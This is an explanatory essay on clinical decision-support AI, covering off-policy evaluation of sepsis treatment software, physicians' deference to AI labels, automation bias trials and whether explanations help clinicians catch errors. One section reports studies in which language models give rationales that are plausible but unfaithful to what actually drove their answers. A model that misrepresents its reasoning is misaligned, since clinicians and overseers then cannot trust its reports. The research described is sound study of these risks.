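0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 76% + 12% = 88%

In 1,000 cases the software makes 120 mistakes, 40 in the 800 routine cases and 80 in the 200 complex ones.

Physicians need little help with routine cases because they already have guidelines and experience for them. If the software is right in 95% of routine cases and 60% of complex ones, and three-quarters of the cases in which physicians consult it are complex, its accuracy in those consultations is about 69%. At a referral hospital where half the cases are complex, the same software would be 77.5% accurate, so a hospital's mix of patients can change the figure even if the software stays the same.

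An accuracy of 60% might still be useful. The software is better than physicians working alone if they get only half of the complex cases right, but worse if they get 70% right. We can't tell from the 88% which is true.

Developers should report the 60% separately, but this figure is also an average. Complex cases include patients with heart failure, liver failure or both, and the software may do well on one group and badly on another. Narrowing the group makes its members more like the patient being treated but leaves fewer records from which to calculate a figure. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. A physician therefore still has to judge which group the patient belongs to, though more test data can inform that judgement.

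"Right" also means right by the standard used in the test, which may not match what the patient wants.

### The sepsis software in 6,928 past patients

The sepsis software that ranks combinations of fluid and vasopressor shows a similar pattern with real patients. Before their experiment with physicians, Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated its recommendations on the records of 6,928 patients, which they had kept out of the training data. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital.

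Nobody can treat these patients again with the software in charge. The researchers therefore used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the software would have recommended. For each four-hour period, it takes the treatment the patient actually received and divides the probability that the software would have chosen it by the probability that clinicians would have. It then multiplies these ratios together as the stay goes on:

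weight = product over periods of (software's probability ÷ clinicians' probability)

The software's probability is close to 1 for the treatment it recommends and close to 0 for any other. Suppose doctors give the recommended treatment to half of the patients of a certain kind. Each period in which a patient receives it roughly doubles that patient's statistical weight, so ten in a row produce a weight of about 1,000. If doctors give the recommended treatment nine times out of ten, the same run produces a weight of only about 3. One period with a different treatment can shrink the weight to almost nothing.

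The method then calculates a weighted average of the patients' scores. A patient's score rose by 15 points for leaving hospital alive and fell by 15 for dying, with small adjustments as organ failure improved or worsened. The software's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.61. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The points are units of this scoring system, so the result does not mean that 2.97 more patients in every hundred would have survived.

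Sivaraman and colleagues then looked at four kinds of difficult case. In the table, a positive number in the third column means the software did better. The last column compares the software's advantage in each group with its advantage among all other patients.

| Patients | Number | Software minus clinicians (95% interval) | Change in advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
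| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |
| Abnormal results in at least five of eight body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
| At least four plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
| Plausible treatments far apart on the grid | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |

The estimates favour the clinicians in three of the four groups, but all three intervals include zero, so the software may have been worse, equal or somewhat better. There is stronger evidence that the software's advantage shrank, with statistically significant drops for patients with many abnormal results and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. The latter group made up 40% of all patients, so complex cases were not rare.

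Severe illness alone made little difference. A patient close to death can still have an obvious treatment, while a less sick patient with low blood pressure and a weak heart may need fluid for the blood pressure but be harmed by it because of the heart.

The software's recommendations also differed from clinicians' decisions more often in complex cases. They matched clinicians' vasopressor decisions 90.5% of the time across all patients, but only 74.6% of the time where the software found at least four plausible treatments. A physician who has heard that the software outperforms clinicians will therefore be asked to defer to it most often where the evidence for deferring is weakest.

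There are also good reasons to doubt the overall result. A few patients with enormous weights can dominate the average, so the researchers capped the largest 0.1% of weights. The clinicians' probabilities are estimates from a second model that uses only what is in the records, so unrecorded differences between patients can distort the evaluation as well as the ranking. Patients also receive many treatments over days in intensive care, which makes it hard to attribute survival to any one decision.

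The evaluation excluded patients who spent less than 12 hours in intensive care and those with orders for comfort care only. It also used patients from the same database as the training data, so it supports a claim about test data but provides little evidence about other hospitals.

The method estimates what would happen if the software's advice were always followed. As Sivaraman and colleagues note, this tests software that decides alone, or clinicians who accept its advice uncritically. Physicians who accept some recommendations and change others could get better or worse results.

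### Physicians who saw the software fail

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians notice that a validated system is wrong when their patients' outcomes contradict it. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

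In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. One physician might by chance have seen more recoveries under one label, but such differences would average out across 105 physicians.

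In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both.

Following the labels also made the error harder to discover. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, and so saw only about three who went without the drug, too few to learn much about what happens without treatment. In the second experiment, physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it as more effective, although this correlation doesn't prove that giving it caused the higher ratings.

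The experiments did not test whether physicians trust anything described as validated. The instructions did not mention whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues think that participants probably assumed someone had, and that labeling it "experimental" might have made them more cautious, but no group saw such a label. In the first experiment, physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability had no significant effect on how far they followed it.

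The physicians' behaviour is also partly defensible. They knew nothing about the disease, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, since the people who develop them normally have far more data than any one doctor. The participants were also recruited through an online survey platform and reported their own profession. In practice, physicians would have a patient's history and examination to go on. Deference is a weaker excuse for the ratings, because the physicians had just seen treated patients recover about as often under either label. In the second experiment, untreated patients recovered just as often.

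### What to take on trust

Physicians on a ward get worse feedback than the participants did. Outcomes arrive days later, if at all, and nobody learns how the same patient would have done on another treatment. Suppose a sepsis alert is right 13% of the time, as one was at Michigan. If alerts are independent, the chance that ten in a row are false is 0.87 to the tenth power, or about 25%. A physician who sees ten false alerts in a row cannot tell whether the software has broken down or is performing as it did in the tests.

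Physicians can reasonably accept the software's average performance without checking it themselves, provided that someone with enough records has measured it. The measurement should cover the version in use, the threshold the hospital has set and patients like the hospital's own. Patel et al. and Wong et al. both call for hospitals to do this locally. Local measurement is still necessary after a regulator has cleared the software.

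The physician still has to check whether the result applies to the patient. For the patient with sepsis and falling blood pressure, this means asking whether the software has the latest readings, whether another condition, such as heart failure, calls for conflicting treatment, and whether the patient wants the outcome that the software uses to rank treatments. Software could help with some of these checks. The sepsis system already calculates how many treatments look plausible and how much they differ, and Sivaraman and colleagues suggest using such measures to flag complex cases on the screen.

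If the physician and the software disagree about a complex case, the overall advantage of 2.97 points is a poor reason to defer to the software. It is an equally poor reason to dismiss the advice, because the intervals for complex cases include the possibility that the software is right more often than the clinicians. The physician has to compare the two plans using what is known about this patient.

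## How ready-made reasons affect judgement

When a recommendation system proposes a different plan from the physician's, it may also give reasons. It can highlight the readings that counted most, show similar past patients, cite a guideline, or write a paragraph supporting the treatment. The physician then has to judge an existing argument for a treatment rather than build one.

### Checking a case instead of building one

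Suppose the software advises giving the patient with sepsis up to a litre of fluid because their blood pressure is 84/50, their lactate is high and they have had no fluid yet. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.) The physician checks the three statements against the chart, finds them all true, and agrees.

An ultrasound scan two years ago showed that the patient also has a weak heart. The displayed reasons leave this out, and because checking a list of reasons is better for finding false statements than omissions, the physician can verify every word without learning about it. A physician working alone might miss the scan too, but would at some point have to ask when fluid is dangerous, which would lead them to consider the patient's heart.

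Ready-made reasons can also include something the physician had overlooked. One of the Bristol doctors whom Clark and colleagues interviewed said, "We all miss things in the data." The reasons are most useful to a physician who also asks what they omit.

### What each kind of explanation lets a clinician check

| Explanation | Example for the sepsis patient | What the clinician can check | What stays open |
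|---|---|---|---|
| Feature highlights | Low blood pressure and high lactate counted most | Whether those readings are correct and recent | Whether they deserve that much weight |
| Similar past cases | Of 20 similar patients on this treatment, 3 died | Whether those patients resemble this one, for example in heart function | Whether they differed in ways nobody recorded |
| Cited guideline | A passage on fluid in septic shock | Whether the passage supports the advice and covers this patient | Whether other passages point the other way |
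| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing for fluid | Whether each statement is true and the conclusion follows | Whether the paragraph describes how the software produced its output |

Showing similar past cases would have an advantage in the sepsis software that Sivaraman and colleagues tested, because the software's ranking is actually based on them. Physicians may not value this. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) showed 19 intensive care physicians four kinds of explanation at once. On a scale from 0 to 4, the physicians rated the usefulness of explanations in general at 3.2, but rated examples from the training data at only 1.4.

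Clinicians' preferences are weak evidence of what helps them. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (Seelam, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, preferred decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no checks) to tables of probabilities and to descriptions of what would have to change for another action to be right. The study did not test whether decision trees led to better decisions than the other formats. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful physicians said an explanation was and how much they looked at it.

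### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it describes what produced the output. Even feature highlights can be plausible without being faithful, because some methods fit a simpler "surrogate" model that imitates the original and then explain the surrogate, which may not work the same way.

A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If it gives a diagnosis before its reasons, the reasons only have to fit that diagnosis and may not show how the model reached it. Putting the reasons first doesn't fully solve the problem, because a pattern in the question may steer the model towards an answer without being mentioned in the reasons. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself cannot guarantee a faithful explanation.

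Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tried to measure the gap with six models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their score is

faithfulness = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts

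One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel of the heart. The model gave the same answer when the researchers removed the jaw and palate findings from the question, but a different answer when they removed the heart defect. Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

That figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they are. A physician who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, crackling breath sounds and an X-ray would usually make the same diagnosis without the fever, but the fever was still one of the reasons. When several findings support the same answer, removing any one of them may change nothing. This would also explain why correct answers scored lower (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts,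 but a well-supported answer would also stay the same without one of the findings. Another error makes the explanations look better than they are, because the models sometimes changed their answers when nothing in the question had changed.

They also put each question to each model ten times. On average, the models gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the model, but the concepts cited in any two runs overlapped by only about 3% to 14%. Different wordings of the same idea may account for part of the low overlap. Still, a physician who reads one rationale sees only one of several that the model might have written for the same answer.

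Physicians also sometimes decide first and find reasons afterwards, but those reasons can still justify the treatment. If a patient has low blood pressure and a strong heart and has had no fluid, these facts support giving fluid, however the software reached its recommendation. But a rationale that misrepresents how the software reached its recommendation is a bad basis for predicting what it will do next. A physician who reads about the heart in one rationale may assume that the software takes heart function into account, and stop checking it in later cases.

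### Do explanations expose errors?

The main argument for showing reasons is that clinicians can use them to catch bad advice. US regulators have relied on this argument, and Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested it in a trial published in JAMA in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial.

The trial involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. They read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations were heatmaps, coloured patches on the chest X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the prediction.

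Clinicians working without AI had an accuracy of about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

These heatmaps were accurate. For the age-biased model, they marked low bone density outside the lungs, which is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour argues that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it communicates. A clinician may mistake a patch of colour over the ribs for imprecise marking of the lung behind them.

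In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion explained by a list of the most important features. Fluid prescriptions differed from those of doctors without advice by 90 ml an hour with the AI suggestion alone and by 85 ml an hour with the explanation. The explanation also made no difference to the size of the shift in vasopressor prescriptions.

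Some doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see this as a paradox for designers, because AI is appealing partly for its ability to find patterns clinicians don't see, and a faithful account of such a pattern will look strange to them. Clinicians who judge an explanation by its familiarity may therefore reject good advice based on an unusual pattern and accept bad advice that comes with textbook reasons.

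In the 2024 simulation, Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to see where physicians looked when the advice was unsafe. Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, and almost all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but with 19 physicians the experiment was too small to show whether this difference was real. The physicians apparently noticed that something was wrong, but there is no good evidence that they used the explanations to find out what.

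An explanation adds less when the advice is already accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when the screen also highlighted parts of the image, but the second gain was not statistically significant. Some experiments cannot test whether people catch wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases where the advice was right.

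### Written rationales and citations

Heatmaps and lists of features explain a recommendation crudely, and a written argument might explain it better. It can include claims that a radiologist can check against the scan, such as that a shadow has smooth edges. Physicians also ask for this kind of support. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) traces much of their scepticism about language models to diagnoses given without adequate evidence. One evaluator objected that a model's response suggested tuberculosis but included no questions about the relevant tests.

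The best evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, a now outdated language model, with its mistakes left in. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

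Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning diagnosed 12.2 percentage points more cases correctly than those without AI, and 7.2 points more than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4.

| Format | Diagnosis and explanation both right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation both wrong |
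|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

The last column only partly supports the conclusion. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses far more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list, but no more often than with a plain diagnosis. If the reasoning had helped them spot errors, the 30.4% for step-by-step reasoning should have been clearly below the 30.6% for the plain diagnosis. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with the plain diagnosis, and the two sets of cases were not identical.

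The middle column shows that radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis at least as often when its step-by-step explanation was wrong as when it was right, which suggests they were not judging the reasoning closely. This did no harm in the experiment, but a radiologist who copied a wrong explanation into a report would have recorded false reasons for the diagnosis.

Part of the 7.2-point gain may come from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though this also removed the cases where the format could have mattered most.

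Other evidence is less favourable. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case, then diagnosed it again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not undo the harm done by biased answers, although the estimates are too imprecise to give much indication of how large that harm was. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a model's diagnoses, and that the explanations themselves contained many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the influence of fluent prose as a plausible concern, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

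Citations should be safer than a prose explanation because a physician can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested cited answers in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The study involved 46 physicians and CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites textbooks and guidelines. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the gain may come from having a second look, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

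The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

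When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues think the problem is passages that address the right topic, such as the right disease or drug, but don't establish the answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who had already accepted it may have rated the citations more favourably.

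The physicians' trust was reasonable, though. In the first column, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions and the physicians ended up right in 101, so they would have done better by switching every time. Apparent support from a citation was a useful sign that CORA was right, but it was also at least part of the reason the remaining errors were hard to catch. A hospital that looks only at average accuracy will miss this second effect.

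### The work of disagreeing

A physician who agrees with a recommendation can use the reasons supplied with it, but one who disagrees has to come up with new reasons and may have to defend them to colleagues who have read the software's reasons. One of the Bristol nurses described something similar with ordinary monitoring data. If the readings suggest that a patient no longer needs a ventilator but the team wants to continue, the nurse said, "you'd have to then almost give a rationale".

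Software that displays reasons for its recommendations reduces the work of agreeing with them and adds to the work of disagreeing. A physician working without AI has to record reasons only for the chosen plan, but one who rejects a recommendation has to explain both why another plan is better and why the displayed reasons fall short. Some clinicians also worry about how a recorded disagreement would look in court.

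The reasons for disagreeing with a recommendation are also often harder to put into words. The Bristol clinicians give great weight to what they learn by looking at the patient from the end of the bed. "Looks worse than this morning" is a real reason to change a plan, but it seems less convincing beside a paragraph citing six laboratory values.

A physician with a strong objection will probably write it down anyway, but one who only slightly prefers another plan may decide, at the end of a long shift, that the difference isn't worth the effort. If so, mild disagreements will tend to go unrecorded, and the record will show physicians endorsing the software with detailed reasons that many of them did not form themselves. None of the experiments described here measured this effect, so its size is unknown.

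It can be fair to require physicians to justify departing from software's advice but not following it. If the software does better than physicians on a certain kind of case, it is reasonable to ask for an argument before they depart from its advice, as Funer and Wiesing hold. Writing the argument down may also reveal that it is weak. This defence depends on the software's record in that kind of case. If physicians must enter a reason on screen for every departure, they must also do so in the complex sepsis cases, where the software had no clear advantage.

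### Reasons a patient can accept

Explanations can also help clinicians talk to patients. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* cites studies of tools that estimate the risk of pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Highlighting individual risk factors helped clinicians interpret the results and explain them to patients. A clinician could, for example, tell a patient that recent surgery raised the estimate, rather than only that the risk is high.

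That explains a prediction, but a treatment needs a further justification. The patient will live with the results and is free to refuse, so the clinician owes the patient a reason that matters by the patient's own values. Suppose the software recommends treatment A to the earlier patient because more patients survive on it. That reason is true and accurately describes how the software ranked the treatments, but it doesn't justify A for this patient, who weighed side effects as heavily as survival and for whom treatment C was therefore better.

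This standard does not require the physician to understand how the software works internally. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, and could justify them by the outcomes of patients who took them. A patient may also reasonably ask for whatever has the best survival record, and for that patient the ranking is itself a good reason. A patient in septic shock may be unable to say anything, so the team has to work from the patient's earlier wishes, the family's account and a presumption in favour of survival.

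Software could include questions about the patient's values and base its rationale on the answers. This helps if the answers also change the ranking. If they change only the wording, a language model can present A as the treatment for someone who wants to see a grandchild grow up and C as the treatment for someone who wants to enjoy the time that is left. The same patient may want both. A physician can check for this by also asking the software for the strongest argument for C. If both arguments are convincing, the physician and patient have to go back to the survival and side-effect figures and decide how much each matters to the patient.

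## What clinicians do with recommendations

A physician who has read a recommendation and its reasons can accept it, reject it, or adapt it by keeping part of the plan and changing the rest. If the software advises up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor for the patient with sepsis, the physician might give the fluid but also start a vasopressor. Some clinicians make their own decision before they look at the software's answer.

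Counting how often clinicians agree with software can overstate or understate its influence. If a physician had already decided to give a litre of fluid and the software recommends the same, the count records an agreement that the software did not cause. Another physician may start a vasopressor only because the software advised it, but give less fluid than it suggested. The count records this as a disagreement, although the advice changed the treatment.

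### The sepsis experiment

Sivaraman and colleagues ran their experiment online in late 2025. They wrote six difficult cases based on real patients. One patient, for example, had borderline blood pressure and a history of heart failure, and had recently received a lot of fluid. Each of the 228 physicians chose treatment in four to six of the cases. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats. Each physician decided one randomly chosen case without advice and saw advice in the assigned format for the rest.

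The five sepsis experts rated the treatments from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the software's advice. A decision counted as optimal if no other treatment for that patient scored higher.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
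| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest, with a p-value of 0.077 after correction for comparing several groups, so its lead of nine percentage points could be chance. It did significantly better than the options-to-avoid format (p = 0.002). The evidence for that difference is a little weaker than it looks, because the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049) in the analysis the researchers had preregistered, which used the full seven-point scores.

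The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is more surprising. The software's advice was poor for most of these patients, and the physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. Yet they chose the software's exact plan more than three times as often as unaided physicians did, and the increase was about as large when the plan was poor as when it was good.

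Physicians seem to have adapted some recommendations instead of rejecting them. Sivaraman and colleagues called a plan adjacent if it matched the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. The table shows how often physicians chose an adjacent plan.

| Quality of the advice | Unaided | With one recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
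| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

When the recommendation was good, physicians chose plans adjacent to it less often, and many presumably switched to the recommended plan. When it was poor, they chose the adjacent plans more often, and these were then much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. For one patient, the advice raised by 24 percentage points the share of physicians who made the vasopressor conditional on the response to fluid, a treatment the software cannot recommend.

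Sivaraman and colleagues think that a recommendation that conflicts with a physician's own plan leads the physician to reassess the patient and then move partway toward the recommendation. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the case, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result. The researchers added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data, to explain what they had found. The rise from 25.5% to 38.8% was not significant on its own (p = 0.09). The contrast between good and poor advice was significant, but much of it comes from the fall under good advice.

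Adaptation also works only if a better plan lies close to the recommended one, and in an experiment with six patients, that may have been luck. Suppose the software advises up to a litre of fluid for a patient whose lungs are filling with fluid and who needs a diuretic. The diuretic is two steps away on the grid. A physician who compromises by moving one step gives neither fluid nor a diuretic, which is better than following the advice but still wrong.

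The two softer formats, options to consider and options to avoid, disappointed the researchers, who had expected them to leave physicians more room to reason. Physicians given options to consider chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% when unaided, and the quality of the list made no significant difference. Some found conflicting options frustrating. Options to avoid did harm when they included a good treatment, reducing the share of physicians who chose such a treatment from 15.5% to 4.1%.

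A longer list does not automatically give the physician more control. A single recommendation does hide the alternatives, but these physicians seem to have thought of the alternatives themselves and to have had more attention left for the patient. Most of them were specialists in academic hospitals, and 78% rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. A trainee who sees only one plan may not have an alternative in mind to adapt it towards.

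### Taking part of the advice

An earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), also found that clinicians adapted recommendations. The researchers asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients with sepsis, the first without AI and the other three with it. The advice came from a copy of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that learned from hospital records which doses of fluid and vasopressor to recommend. The researchers chose moments when the model's recommendations differed from what most clinicians had done.

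Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every case. Three accepted or rejected it as a whole, depending on how sure they felt, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve weighed the parts of a recommendation separately, which the study calls negotiating. One agreed to start a vasopressor, looked at the chart again, noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to give fluid as well. Another did not object to the vasopressor but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. A third already agreed with the treatment and was happy to take the exact dose from the software, as "one less decision that I have to tax myself or burden myself with".

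The advice influenced even some clinicians who did not follow it. One said the recommendation had made them think more about vasopressors than usual, but they still gave only the fluid they had planned. In a hospital's records, this would look like a rejection of the advice.

In this study, clinicians chose exactly what the software advised in about 42% of decisions with AI and 33% without it. Their agreement with the plan that most senior physicians had chosen unaided was 50% with AI and 63% without it. Of the 36 decisions made with AI that departed from the seniors' plan, only 6 fully matched the software's advice. The advice appears to have moved clinicians away from the seniors' plan without leading them to fully adopt the software's. The differences between decisions made with and without AI were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence of this effect.

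Eleven clinicians wanted more information from the bedside before deciding. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluid, they would walk into the room, raise the patient's legs and do an ultrasound scan. Raising the legs returns blood to the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. Examining the patient may be the best available response to a disagreement, because it adds evidence that neither the physician nor the software had used. Experiments with written cases don't allow this, so they may understate what clinicians can contribute. They also leave out the needs of other patients, which might keep the physician from doing the examination.

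### Deciding before looking

Clinicians can adapt a recommendation only if they see it before they decide. *Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system* (Johnson, Evans and colleagues, 2015) studied software that advised English chest pain clinics on tests and drugs for suspected angina, which is pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. Clinicians typed in the patient's symptoms and risk factors, and the software followed national guidelines to estimate the probability of heart disease and recommend what to do next.

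Clinicians used the software for 86% of patients and followed its advice on whether to order a test in 75% of cases. Johnson and colleagues also worked out what it would have recommended for patients seen before it arrived. Clinicians had made the same choice in 74% of those cases, so nearly all of the agreement would have happened without the software.

Johnson and colleagues sat in on 40 consultations. In two thirds of them, the clinician told the patient the decision and used the software after the patient had left the room. Clinicians disagreed with the software's advice about tests in almost half of the observed cases, and they kept to their original decision every time. They valued the software mainly for reassurance, so the researchers call it "decision feedback" rather than decision support.

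The researchers also saw some clinicians tailor their answers to the software's three questions for classifying pain, either to match their own judgement or to get a particular recommendation. Agreement reached this way is even weaker evidence that the software influenced the clinician, because the clinician has in effect chosen the advice.

The clinicians had practical reasons for making little use of the software. They had to type the same data into two systems. Following new national guidance, the software left out the treadmill test they relied on, and it recommended scans that the hospital didn't offer or had long waits for. Nurses could not prescribe the drugs it suggested. Johnson and colleagues concluded that it had little chance of improving patients' health and abandoned plans for a larger trial. Clinicians might well have used a faster system connected to the patient's record more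 often, but frequent use would not have shown that it influenced their decisions.

Emergencies can produce the same pattern for a different reason. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested software for treating injured children, where a team has minutes to decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Thirty-five clinicians listened to spoken reports of 12 cases against a countdown clock. For some cases they had no AI. For others, a display collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones during the report, and for the rest it also gave recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

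Clinicians who saw both findings and recommendations had significantly higher odds of a correct decision than without AI (1.8 times as high). Findings alone made no significant difference. As in the sepsis experiment, direct advice gave the better result, although the two displays did not differ significantly.

It is hard to say how the recommendations helped, because in about a third of decisions clinicians had answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. A correct recommendation appeared in time for 203 decisions, and the clinicians' final answers matched it in 132. In 88 of these, they had chosen the answer before seeing the recommendation. Another 29 were first answers given after it appeared, and only 15 were switches from a wrong answer to the right one. Mastrianni and colleagues also found no significant effect of whether the recommendation was correct,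 which would be surprising if clinicians were following the recommendations. Several clinicians said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think, and one emergency physician found this useful even when the AI was wrong.

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. Designers could give the recommendations more influence by showing them earlier, when more can still be changed, but the software would then have fewer findings to use and would be wrong more often.

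### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

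NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups looked at the suggestions, though they didn't have to. Physicians who got error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

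The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to wrong AI advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. No group worked without GPT-4o either, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment that did have an unaided baseline, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were alone.

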